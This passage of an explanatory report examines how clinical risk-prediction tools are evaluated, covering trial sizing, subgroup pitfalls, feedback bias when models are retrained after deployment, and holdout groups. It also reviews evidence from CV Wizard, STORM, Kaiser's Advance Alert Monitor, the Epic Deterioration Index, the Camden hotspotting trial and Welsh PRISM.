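All three trials need a similar number of events, but collecting them takes 12 times as many patients in the lowest-risk stratum as in the highest. Researchers with a limited budget therefore tend to recruit high-risk patients. Hospitals then switch the tool on only for the kind of patients in the trials, so their own records can't show how it affects lower-risk patients either. People can easily mistake this lack of evidence for evidence that the tool doesn't help those patients.

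Low-risk patients are easier to find, though. In the earlier population, 10% of people were in the top stratum and 60% in the bottom one. Filling both arms would mean scoring about 36,000 people for the low-risk trial, only twice the 18,000 needed for the high-risk one. A trial in low-risk patients may be quite practical if the alert takes little staff time and the health record already captures the outcome. Such a trial is much harder to justify for a program of home visits.

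Testing whether the effect differs between strata takes even more patients. With two strata of equal size and similar event rates, detecting a difference in effect between them as large as the overall effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect.

### Mistakes in reading the results

Readers of trials in this field, including the cardiovascular and opioid trials in the next section, should watch for several mistakes. The invented trial below shows two of them.

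| Stratum | Events without the alert | Events with the alert | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Absolute reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 25% (9% to 38%) | 5.0 points (1.7 to 8.3) |
| Low risk | 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 25% (−46% to 61%) | 0.5 points (−0.6 to 1.6) |

The estimated relative reduction is the same in both strata, but it is statistically significant only for high-risk patients. The low-risk estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm, so these results do not show that the alert works only at high risk. To find out whether the effect differs, analysts have to compare the two effects with each other instead of testing each against zero.

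Whether the effect differs by risk also depends on whether it is measured as a relative or an absolute reduction. There is no sign of a difference in the relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is 4.5 points larger in the high-risk stratum, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 8. The absolute difference is what matters for targeting.

Researchers can also find a difference by chance if they test enough subgroups. If an alert has no effect on anyone and they test 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Moving the cutoff between high and low risk after seeing the results creates the same problem. Researchers should define the strata and the test in advance. They should assign patients to strata using risk scores from before randomisation, because the alert may change later scores.

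Another mistake is to count only the visits at which clinicians chose to use the tool. In the review of 55 studies described earlier, clinicians used the tools on about a third of the occasions when they could have. Suppose a tool has no effect, and 10% of patients have an event in clinics with and without it. Doctors in the clinics with the tool use it at 340 of 1,000 visits, mostly for stable patients with time to talk, and 5% of those patients have an event. Comparing only those patients with all patients in the other clinics would make the tool appear to halve the risk, so the comparison should include all 1,000 visits.

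### When success misleads the model

After launch, an effective tool can spoil the data its developers need to update it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of an event without the intervention. The alert fires when predicted risk reaches 15%, and the intervention halves their risk, so only 10 of them have an event. A model retrained on these records predicts a 10% risk for similar patients, so they no longer get the alert, and 20 of the next 100 have an event. The next retrained model predicts a 20% risk, and the alert returns.

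*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that repeated retraining can make scores swing between two values like this. The scores can also settle at a level where they correctly predict the result of their own use. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If such patients score 30% and doctors treat half of them, 30% will have an event, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who knew that the untreated risk was 50% might treat more of them.

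*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) estimates the size of the problem in simulations based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The researchers set a mortality model to identify 90% of deaths, then retrained it once after simulated use. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%, depending on how often clinicians followed the model and how well the intervention worked. Another effective model can also reduce specificity, which fell by 8% to 15% when the researchers built the mortality model after a kidney-injury model was already in use.

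False positives may increase even when the AUC looks stable. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which repeated model updates could have this effect. Retraining on the full history worked better than retraining on only recent data, probably because the older records included patients whose care the model had not yet influenced.

### Holdout groups and their cost

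Developers can avoid the bias by keeping a small random group of patients for whom the tool produces no score, and retraining only on them. Doctors can still give these patients any treatment. Retraining instead on patients who had a score but no treatment would bring back confounding. The random holdout also serves as the control group in a continuing trial, so the hospital can keep checking whether the tool helps. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests repeating such a test at intervals, reserving some cases each time to find out whether predictions are changing outcomes.

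The holdout should be big enough to train a good model but no bigger than necessary. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size for a score that guides the use of aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave 10,271, or about 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. Both figures are rough because the researchers had to use synthetic data for part of the calculation. They also seem to have assumed in their formula that aspirin reduces the risk by 63%, although the trial they cite found a reduction of about 37%.

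A small hospital would find this harder. If a tool lowered risk from 20% to 15% and the hospital withheld it from 50 of its 1,000 high-risk patients, it would expect 10 events among those 50. That is 2.5 more than with the tool, but still far too few to train a model. Several hospitals could pool the data from their holdouts.

The ethical objection to a holdout is that some patients go without a tool that their doctors believe would help them. Chislett and colleagues consider asking for volunteers, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be wrong for everyone else. Holding out whole clinics gives patients at the same clinic the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout without consent could be defensible for a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission within a year, because family doctors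 have time to notice problems in other ways.

They firmly reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which rescores hospital patients every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could kill someone. The strength of that objection depends on how good the evidence is that the model helps. In an outside evaluation cited by Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, so patients might lose little if the model were not used for them.

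Instead of withholding the tool from some patients, analysts can try to estimate what each patient's risk would have been without the intervention, for example by weighting untreated patients as in the Danish study. This requires records of who got an alert, what staff did and why, which Chislett and colleagues say most British healthcare settings can't yet supply. The weaknesses of weighting described earlier are also likely to be worst for high-risk patients, for whom a score that is too low is most dangerous. Liley and colleagues also suggest specifying exactly what staff should do at each score, which makes the intervention's effect easier to account for but leaves clinicians less room for judgment.

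Leaving the model alone also has a drawback, since it becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout is often the less ethical choice, because it spreads the errors across all patients. A holdout is easiest to defend when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it works. A hospital that waits until it needs to retrain may have to withdraw the tool from patients who already depend on it.

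## What happened when alerts and recommendations went to high-risk patients?

Randomised trials of alerts and recommendations for high-risk patients have mostly found small or uncertain benefits, often because staff seldom acted on the advice. Non-randomised studies report larger benefits, including fewer deaths. The main examples are in heart disease prevention, opioid prescribing and the care of hospital patients who are getting worse.

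### A heart-disease tool in community health centers

CV Wizard is software that recommends ways to lower a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke. When an eligible patient arrives for a visit, an alert prompts staff to open or print a page showing the patient's ten-year risk and the treatments that would reduce it. HealthPartners, a large American health system, developed it for its own clinics. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support at Community Health Centers* (Gold, Larson and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 70 clinics that serve mainly people on low incomes.

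The tool selects patients by their reversible risk as well as their total risk. Reversible risk is a patient's current risk minus the risk they would have if their blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors met guideline targets. Suppose two men both have a 25% risk. If treatment could bring the first man's risk down to 13%, his reversible risk is 12 percentage points. If the second man's risk comes mostly from his age, his might be only 4 points. Ranking patients by reversible risk is close to ranking them by benefit, but it assumes that they will reach every target.

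The alert appeared for patients aged 40 to 75 with a reversible risk above 10%. It also appeared for patients of that age with diabetes or artery disease if at least one risk factor was uncontrolled. Because of this second rule, nearly two thirds of the 18,578 patients in the trial had a reversible risk below 10%.

The researchers randomised the 15 organisations that ran the clinics. Eight organisations, with 42 clinics, got the tool. In the other 28 clinics, the software calculated patients' risks but showed nothing to staff. Staff who had the tool used it at only 19.8% of eligible visits.

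Over a year, average reversible risk rose by 0.4 points in the clinics with the tool and fell by 0.1 points in the control clinics. Patients at high risk did no better with the tool than without it.

| Reversible risk at the start | Change in clinics with the tool | Change in control clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | +1.3 points | +1.2 points |
| 10% to below 20% | −0.7 points | −1.2 points |
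| 20% or more | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |

In the top risk stratum, the fall was 4.8 points with the tool and nearly as large without it, so anyone who compared only before and after would have wrongly attributed the whole fall to the tool.

The control clinics' advantage overall and in the middle stratum was statistically significant, but it probably doesn't mean the tool did harm. With only 15 organisations, chance left the two groups quite different. Non-Hispanic white patients made up 61% of the control group and 35% of the group whose clinics had the tool. Control patients also started with a higher reversible risk, 9.7% compared with 7.9%, so they had more room to improve.

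The trial was also less precise than expected for its size. Gold and colleagues allowed for similarities between patients at the same clinic but not between clinics run by the same organisation. Organisations supplied an average of about 1,240 patients each. If 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between organisations, the formula given earlier for randomised clinics implies that the trial needed about 26 times as many patients as one that randomised individuals. It would then provide about as much information as an individually randomised trial of 720 patients, although adjusting for patients' starting risk would raise that number.

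### A benefit that depends on who used the tool

Gold and colleagues also report a more encouraging result among patients with a reversible risk of 20% or more. Reversible risk fell by 4.4 points in the 630 patients for whom staff had used the tool at least once, and by 2.7 points in 243 similar patients from the control clinics.

Organisations were randomly assigned to get the tool, but staff chose when to use it, so randomisation doesn't prevent bias in this comparison. Staff may have opened the tool when they had more time or when a patient seemed ready to change. The researchers matched patients on age, income, number of visits and several other characteristics, but could not match them on motivation or on how rushed the doctor was.

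The trial's figures give a strong reason to doubt that using the tool caused the difference. In the clinics with the tool, the 936 patients in this stratum improved by an average of 4.8 points. If the 630 for whom staff used it improved by 4.4, the other 306 must have improved by about 5.6. This estimate is approximate because the two analyses adjusted differently, but it gives no sign that patients did better when staff used the tool. The apparent benefit arises because the matched control patients improved by only 2.7 points, whereas control patients in the same stratum improved by 4.5 on average.

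Another analysis grouped patients with a reversible risk of 10% or more by how often staff used the tool.

| Use of the tool | Change in reversible risk | Change in matched control patients |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2.4 points | −2.9 points |
| Once | −2.4 points | −2.3 points |
| More than once | −1.7 points | Close to zero |

Gold and colleagues suggest that the benefit may grow with repeated use, since only the patients in the bottom row did clearly better than their controls. But those patients improved the least of the three groups with access to the tool. The control patients had no access, yet their results ranged from almost no change to a fall of 2.9 points. Patients with repeated use averaged 11.3 visits after the first one, compared with about 7 in the other two groups. Their matched controls therefore also had many visits, and may have been sicker than other control patients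 in ways the records did not capture.

In their discussion, Gold and colleagues say that patients with a total risk above 20% improved more in the clinics with the tool. But in their results table, these patients' total risk fell less in those clinics (1.0 points) than in the control clinics (1.4 points).

### The same approach in other clinics

An earlier trial of CV Wizard, *Clinical decision support directed to primary care patients and providers* (2018), had a better result. It randomised 20 primary care clinics and followed 7,914 adults at high cardiovascular risk. Staff printed the recommendations at 75% of targeted visits. After a year, average ten-year risk was 22.5% in the clinics with the tool and 24.4% in the others. If that difference lasted and the risk equations were right, the tool would prevent one heart attack or stroke over ten years for about every 53 patients.

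Gold and colleagues attribute the weaker result in community health centers mainly to low use. That is plausible, since the tool was much the same as in earlier trials and staff used it about a quarter as often. But the patients also differed, since most of those at the community health centers had diabetes, while the earlier trials of the tool's effect on overall risk involved adults without diabetes or heart disease. The community clinics also varied more in how they prepared patients for visits, which made it harder to train staff.

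In *Effect of Clinical Decision Support on Cardiovascular Risk Among Adults*, Rossom, Crain and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system on 8,937 people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. People with these conditions die at more than twice the rate of other people, most often from heart disease. The researchers randomised primary care clinics in three health systems and analysed 76 of them. The software prompted staff to print one page of recommendations for the doctor and another for the patient.

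Patients were eligible with just one risk factor above its target, so the trial could compare the tool's effect at very different levels of risk. Over a year, modifiable risk (a measure similar to reversible risk) fell by about 1% of its starting value with the tool and rose by about 4% without it. After adjustment, the ratio of the two changes was 0.96, a relative reduction of 4%. The reduction was nearly the same in every stratum.

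| Modifiable risk at the start | Patients | Relative reduction | Risk after a year without the tool | Implied absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 2% | 4,856 | 4% | 0.88% | 0.04 points |
| 2% to 5% | 2,132 | 4% | 3.26% | 0.13 points |
| 5% to 10% | 1,039 | 3% | 5.61% | 0.17 points |
| Above 10% | 910 | 4% | 10.67% | 0.43 points |

This pattern favours risk-based targeting, because the absolute reduction is about 12 times as large in the top stratum as in the bottom one. If everyone in the trial had the tool and the reductions lasted, the top tenth of patients would account for nearly 40% of the events prevented.

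But the benefit is small even for high-risk patients. With a reduction of 0.43 percentage points, clinicians would need to use the tool for about 230 of these patients to prevent one event in ten years. Rossom and colleagues found no significant change in any single risk factor, and the overall result reflects several small improvements combined. Like the other CV Wizard trials, theirs measured predicted risk and did not test whether patients had fewer heart attacks.

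### Does ranking the recommendations help?

CV Wizard ranks its recommendations by how much each would lower the patient's risk. *Does Clinical Decision Support Increase Appropriate Medication Prescribing for Cardiovascular Risk Reduction?* (Boston, Larson and colleagues, 2023) used data from the community health center trial to see whether doctors followed that ranking. The analysis covered 106,769 visits by 29,771 patients for whom the software recommended a new drug.

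| Recommended drug | Prescribed when staff used the tool | Prescribed when they did not | Prescribed in control clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.9% | 29.6% | 34.9% |
| Cholesterol | 11.3% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Stopping smoking | 9.9% | 6.8% | 6.6% |

In the clinics with the tool, blood-pressure prescribing was 5.3 points higher at visits where staff used it than at visits where they didn't. But the control clinics, where staff couldn't see the tool, prescribed just as often. The simplest explanation is that staff used the tool at visits where a new prescription was already more likely.

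Cholesterol drugs look more promising, because prescribing at visits where staff used the tool was also higher than in the control clinics. But staff used the tool at only a minority of visits. If they used it at 19.8% of these visits, as in the trial overall, the average prescribing rate in the clinics with the tool was about 8.4%, slightly below the control clinics' 8.7%. For smoking, the same calculation gives 7.4% in the clinics with the tool and 6.6% in the control clinics.

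Doctors were more likely to prescribe the drugs that the software ranked higher. They prescribed blood pressure drugs at 36.9% of visits where these were one of the top two priorities and 25.2% where they ranked lower. For diabetes drugs, the figures were 41.9% and 22.0%. Boston and colleagues found a similar pattern in the control clinics, where doctors couldn't see the ranking, so doctors probably already put the most urgent problems first. The exception was cholesterol drugs, which doctors prescribed less often when they ranked higher (7.6% against 12.6%), perhaps because some patients resist taking them.

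### Case reviews for veterans taking opioids

The US Veterans Health Administration's Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) is a dashboard that estimates the chance that a patient prescribed opioids will have an overdose or suicide-related event within a year. It also lists the patient's risk factors and suggests ways to reduce the danger, such as supplying naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose.

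In 2018 the agency ordered its medical centers to review the care of every patient in the highest risk category. A team with expertise in areas such as pain and addiction had to review each patient's prescriptions and agree on a plan. At first the category covered the top 1% of patients, with a predicted risk above 16.56%. The agency then widened it to the top 5%, with a risk above 6.09%. It randomly assigned the 140 centers to make the change in either February or August 2019, which made the rollout a stepped-wedge trial.

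The trial therefore tested where to put the cut-off. Among 44,042 patients between the top 1% and the top 5% for risk, it compared those whose center had widened the category with those whose center had not. It excluded the top 1%, who were subject to review throughout, so it can't show whether reviews helped the patients at greatest risk.

| Result | Before widening | After widening |
|---|---|---|
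| Patients who had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Patients who died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The primary outcomes were overdoses, falls, accidents, suicide-related events and other serious adverse events within 127 days. The researchers found no significant effect on these outcomes after adjustment. Patients who had a review may have seen more doctors, who then recorded more events. This could have hidden a real reduction, but the trial provides no evidence of one.

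Deaths are less vulnerable to this problem because the agency records them whether or not the patient visits a clinic. The raw death rates were almost equal, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). Analysts of a stepped-wedge trial have to adjust for changes over time, so the gap between the raw and adjusted results isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that the result depends heavily on how well they adjusted. The researchers also added mortality as an exploratory outcome after the trial began.

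Case reviews seem unlikely to have produced such a large effect. An odds ratio of 0.78 would lower a 6.7% death rate to about 5.3%, a reduction of 1.4 points, but only an extra 25.6% of patients had reviews. To account for the whole reduction, reviews would have had to lower the risk of death among those extra patients by about 5.5 points, or four fifths, within four months. The dashboard may have helped in other ways, and patients in the wider category received an average of 0.5 more measures to reduce risk. Doctors may also have chosen the patients in most danger for review. Even so, chance or imperfect adjustment seems more likely to explain much of the result.

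By contrast, a later analysis of the trial, covering 28,251 veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder, found that the wider mandate was associated with higher odds of death within 90 days (odds ratio 1.74, 1.06 to 2.87). Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds ratio was 5.87 (1.85 to 18.58), but this subgroup analysis was post hoc, and its very wide interval leaves the size of any harm unclear. One possible explanation is that case reviews led some doctors to stop opioids in patients who were dependent on them. But the reviews may also have changed which patients received the diagnosis, so the groups may not have been comparable.

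Widening the category made about five times as many patients eligible for review. Many centers struggled with the extra work, and fewer than a third of the newly eligible patients had a review. Some centers may also have started reviewing more patients before they had to, which would make the mandate's effect look smaller than it was.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, built a tool called the Advance Alert Monitor for patients on ordinary hospital wards. Every hour, it estimates each patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours, and it triggers an alert if the risk is 8% or more. Its AUC over all scores is 0.82. At the 8% cut-off, it identifies 49% of the patients who deteriorate and produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

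Ward staff don't see the alerts. A nurse at a remote center checks the patient's record, then calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital. Rapid response teams treat ward patients who suddenly get worse, and their nurses have no regular patients. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who may move the patient to intensive care, change the treatment or arrange palliative care.

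*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated the program as it spread to 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. The study compared two groups of hospital stays. In 15,487 stays, patients crossed the cut-off after the program began, and 15.8% died within 30 days. In the other 28,462, patients would have triggered an alert if the program had been running, and 20.4% died within 30 days. After adjustment, the relative risk was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The estimated absolute reduction of 3.8 percentage points means one fewer death for about every 26 patients who crossed the cut-off.

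Most deaths occurred among patients who did not cross the cut-off, as expected from Rose's argument about high-risk strategies. Patients crossed the cut-off in only 8% of ward stays. Based on the published rates, those stays account for about 28% of deaths within 30 days of admission. The program avoided an estimated 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward patients, compared with a death rate of about 54 per 1,000.

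The study's main weakness is that most hospitals did not start in random order. Managers began with the three hospitals expected to have the most deaths and other bad outcomes, in random order, and scheduled the other 16 by geography and staffing. The analysis adjusted for trends over time and for how ill patients were, but other changes in care could still explain some of the difference.

Some results suggest that other changes played a part. Escobar found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments patients received, so it is unclear what the alerts changed. Patients who never crossed the cut-off also became less likely to enter intensive care, which the alerts can't have caused directly. Their relative risk was 0.94, compared with 0.91 among patients who did cross it. But the death rate among patients below the cut-off hardly changed,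 with a relative risk of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), so a general improvement in care is less likely to explain the whole fall in deaths.

The hospitals that had used the program for the shortest time had some of the largest improvements. The unadjusted death rate fell by 4 to 7 points in the first six hospitals to start, and by 5 to 14 points in the last six, which had the program for less than four months before the study ended. Some of this difference is noise, because the last six had few patients after they started the program. Escobar also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may have slightly favoured the hospitals that started late.

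### Stanford's alert at the cut-off

Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that is recalculated every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches 65, the system alerts the patient's nurse and doctor and prompts them to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. They then decide together what to do, and the protocol requires no particular treatment.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the alert with a regression discontinuity design. Of 9,938 patients on the participating wards, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the cut-off. Crossing the cut-off lowered the chance of a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated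 change in hospital deaths was −0.4 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to 5.6), so a large benefit or a large harm remains possible.

The main result is fragile, because the confidence interval began to include zero when Gallo and colleagues included patients more than 9 points from the cut-off of 65. But they found no significant jump at the cut-off in data from before the alert began, when there should have been none. Age and other illnesses were also similar on either side of the cut-off.

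They also used each patient's highest score, which risks the bias that Hait describes. They argue that this bias would probably make the benefit look smaller. They found no unusual bunching of scores near 65, though that check can miss the bias.

The choice of outcome may matter more, because rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care depend partly on staff decisions. If a nurse and doctor meet at the bedside and decide they can manage without the rapid response team, the study records one fewer bad outcome, even if the patient is no better off. Avoiding the call may still save staff time, but that is a different benefit from preventing a cardiac arrest.

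### Automatic calls at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the same index but responds to it differently. When it began testing the index at its main hospital in 2023, it set the highest alert level at 60. According to Becker's Hospital Review, managers chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse.

Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% and the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that the automatic notifications were also associated with a higher number of rapid response calls. Extra calls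 were part of the intervention at RWJBarnabas, whereas fewer calls counted as a success at Stanford.

The tool may not have caused the fall in deaths, because patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Adjusting for recorded differences removed about a quarter of the apparent effect, which was a 24% fall in the odds of death before adjustment. Better record-keeping could also have exaggerated the effect. If nurses measure vital signs more often after a hospital introduces a tool, more patients with brief, mild problems may reach a high score, which would lower the death rate among high-risk patients even if the tool saved no one.

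The hospitals also changed several things at once. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* lists staff education, greater clinician awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic calls as likely contributors. In its announcement, RWJBarnabas Health credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower mortality.

### Does the response matter more than the model?

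The tools triggered very different amounts of work, from printing a page to sending a nurse to the bedside.

| Program | What the tool triggered | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV Wizard, 20 clinics | Staff printed recommendations at 75% of targeted visits | Ten-year risk 1.9 points lower | Randomised |
| CV Wizard, 70 clinics | Staff used recommendations at 19.8% of eligible visits | No benefit | Randomised |
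| STORM | Team reviews for 29.8% of patients, up from 4.2% | No change in serious adverse events, conflicting results on deaths | Randomised |
| Advance Alert Monitor | A remote nurse checked the record and called a rapid response nurse | Relative risk of death 0.84 | Staggered start, mostly not random |
| Epic index, Stanford | The nurse and doctor met and used a checklist | Fewer escalations, no clear effect on deaths | Patients near the cut-off |
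| Epic index, RWJBarnabas | The software alerted the rapid response team | Odds of death 18% lower | Not randomised |

Model accuracy doesn't explain these differences well. Edelson and colleagues compared early warning scores and found that the Epic index had an AUC of 0.808, below the 0.829 of the much simpler NEWS. Some of these researchers have ties to the company behind eCART, the score that did best, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour NEWS over the Epic index. Two hospital systems report better outcomes with the Epic index despite its lower AUC. When Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of NEWS, nurses largely ignored the alerts, and neither deaths nor moves to intensive care changed, according to Escobar.

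Similarly, CV Wizard did better in the clinics where staff used it more. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) credits the program's workflow and close cooperation between staff, as well as the software. A dedicated nurse may be more likely to act on a warning than a ward nurse who is looking after several patients. The remote nurses also spare ward staff from false alarms.

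But study quality explains the pattern about as well as the type of response does. The two programs with clear reductions in deaths both had dedicated responders, and neither evaluation was a randomised trial. Kollef and colleagues had earlier run a randomised trial, which Escobar describes as rigorous, of automated alerts sent to a rapid response team. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and moves to intensive care did not change. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it may have missed a modest benefit, but it tested a similar kind of response with a stronger design than the larger studies had.

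An effective response may not need to focus on high-risk patients. Escobar cites a study of 292 Australian hospitals whose rapid response systems used scores that staff calculated by hand. Deaths were already falling before the hospitals introduced these systems, and the additional improvement came among low-risk patients.

Escobar recommends measuring the contributions of the model and the clinical response separately. A trial could randomly assign half of a group of hospitals to use a more accurate score and, in a separate draw, assign half to have a dedicated response team. Some hospitals would then have both, some one and some neither. If the team reduced deaths as much with NEWS as with the more accurate score, hospitals would do better to spend money on nurses than on a more complex model.

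## What happened when care programmes chose patients by risk or by predicted benefit?

Care programs give patients weeks or months of help from nurses and social workers, who phone or visit them, review their medicines and arrange appointments. A place in a program costs far more than an alert, so the choice of patients matters more. Many programs choose the people who use hospitals most, because spending is so concentrated that 5% of people in the United States account for half of annual health spending. Two prominent randomised trials, one of a program for heavy hospital users and one of a risk score, found no overall fall in hospital admissions. Some health systems have tried choosing patients by predicted benefit instead. Their projections are impressive, but a randomised trial at Kaiser Permanente was inconclusive.

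### The Camden trial

The best-known programme for heavy hospital users began in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition, a local health organisation, used daily hospital data to find people who kept coming back, an approach called hotspotting. A *New Yorker* article made the programme famous, and federal money helped other cities copy it.

To qualify, a hospital patient needed at least one other admission in the previous six months, at least two chronic conditions, and at least two further problems such as homelessness, drug use or a long list of medicines. Such people made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. On average, staff visited each patient at home about eight times, phoned about nine times and went with them to two or three medical appointments.

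Between 2014 and 2017, researchers randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the program or to usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the program group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the program group, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. This rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Kaiser Permanente later estimated that its program prevented about 9% of readmissions. The same relative reduction in Camden would have been less than 6 percentage points.

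### Why patients improve without help

The share of patients admitted to hospital fell by a similar amount in the Camden program and its control group. Every patient in the program had been in hospital at least once in the six months before enrolling, and 62% went back in the six months after. Without a control group, that drop of 38 percentage points would have made the program look very successful.

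This is regression to the mean. People chosen because they are doing unusually badly tend to do better afterwards, even if nobody helps them. Imagine a town where 500 people with serious chronic illness have a 50% chance of a hospital admission in any six months, and 9,500 others have a 5% chance. In one six-month period, about 250 of the first group and 475 of the second are admitted. Suppose the town enrols all 725, most of them fairly healthy people who have had a bad few months, in a programme that does nothing. In the next six months, about 125 of the first group and 24 of the second are admitted again, so the share admitted falls from 100% to 21%.

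A good risk model reduces the problem by telling the two groups apart, but it can't capture every reason for a bad spell. A randomised control group accounts for the remaining regression, because its patients regress too. The protocol for a newer Dutch trial, *Hotspotters Project*, uses a stepped-wedge design in which patients wait two to eight months before the programme starts, so researchers can measure how much their use of care falls without it. That trial also chooses patients by heavy use of care rather than predicted benefit.

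### Did Camden help the patients who took part?

After the trial, the Camden Coalition's *Healthcare hotspotting* noted that the trial's patients had more complex needs than those in trials of other programs, and that the sample was too small to analyse subgroups. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), several of whom work for the Coalition, still looked for one subgroup, the patients most likely to take part fully, in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*.

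The analysts first identified which of the program's patients had engaged, using measures such as receiving at least three hours of help in the first two weeks. They then trained a model to predict engagement from facts recorded before randomisation, and used it to score the patients in both arms. This let them compare likely participants who got the program with likely participants who didn't, which is fairer than comparing actual participants with everyone else.

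Among the 156 patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of those in the programme and 31.2% of the controls went back to hospital within 30 days. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.97). At 180 days, the trial's original endpoint, the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, and the confidence interval was consistent with no effect.

The result is a reason to run another trial, but weak evidence that the program worked. Yang and colleagues defined engagement after the original results were known and examined six measures of readmission in progressively smaller groups. They also trained their model on the same program patients it then scored, so those patients' scores partly reflected whether they had actually engaged, while the controls' scores were only predictions. If the patients who engaged would have done well anyway, this would make the program look more effective than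 it was. Few of the likely participants were homeless and none had a recent arrest, so a program that chose patients this way would exclude many of the people Camden set out to help.

### A risk score in Welsh general practice

British health services tried to find high-risk patients earlier by scoring everyone registered with a family doctor. NHS England committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to pay general practices to identify these patients and manage their care. More than 95% of practices took part, but a planned national evaluation never happened.

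Wales did have a trial, the stepped-wedge study mentioned earlier. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, studied 32 practices with 230,099 patients. The practices got two hours of training and software called PRISM, which uses 37 facts about each patient to estimate the chance of an emergency admission in the next year. A separate government scheme paid them to review the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, which they had to start doing once they had the software. Each practice decided for itself what to do for these patients.

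After adjustment, emergency admissions rose by 1%, and emergency department visits and time in hospital each rose by 3%. Costs rose by £76 per patient per year (confidence interval £46 to £106), and deaths didn't change. The model's AUC was 0.75, about as good as other scores of its kind, so an unusually bad model doesn't explain these results.

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the lists alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them quicker to send patients to hospital. That may have happened in some cases, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Staff logged in to PRISM only 260 times, although most practices printed out lists. An extra £76 for each patient adds up to about £17 million a year, or £67,000 per login. About three fifths of the extra cost came from the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom practices had the least reason to review. Some other change during the study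 probably caused much of the rise.

The results for the highest-risk patients are also unclear, because they depend on how admissions were analysed. Snooks and colleagues report that emergency admissions increased most in this group, but that result comes from a logarithmic transformation, which reduces the influence of patients with very many admissions. Before the transformation, patients in the top 0.5% averaged 3.30 emergency admissions a year with PRISM and 3.48 without it. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the score reduced emergency admissions overall, but weaker reason to think that it increased them.

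### The idea of impactibility

Before these trials, some researchers suspected that high-risk patients were not always the right ones to help. Lewis (2010) described "impactibility models", which refine a list of high-risk patients by estimating whose outcomes a programme can change. A model can be used to give priority to people with diseases that respond well to preventive care, leave out people who are unlikely to respond, or match each person to the type of help that suits them. Lewis warned that leaving people out has serious implications for equity and access.

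The disappointing trials made choosing patients by predicted benefit more attractive, because a programme that has no effect on average among the highest-risk patients may still help some of them.

### How North Carolina predicted savings

Community Care of North Carolina manages care for more than 1.6 million people on Medicaid and can give intensive support to fewer than 1% of them at a time. In DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy for Greater Return*, two of its staff describe how it built a score that predicts savings instead of risk:

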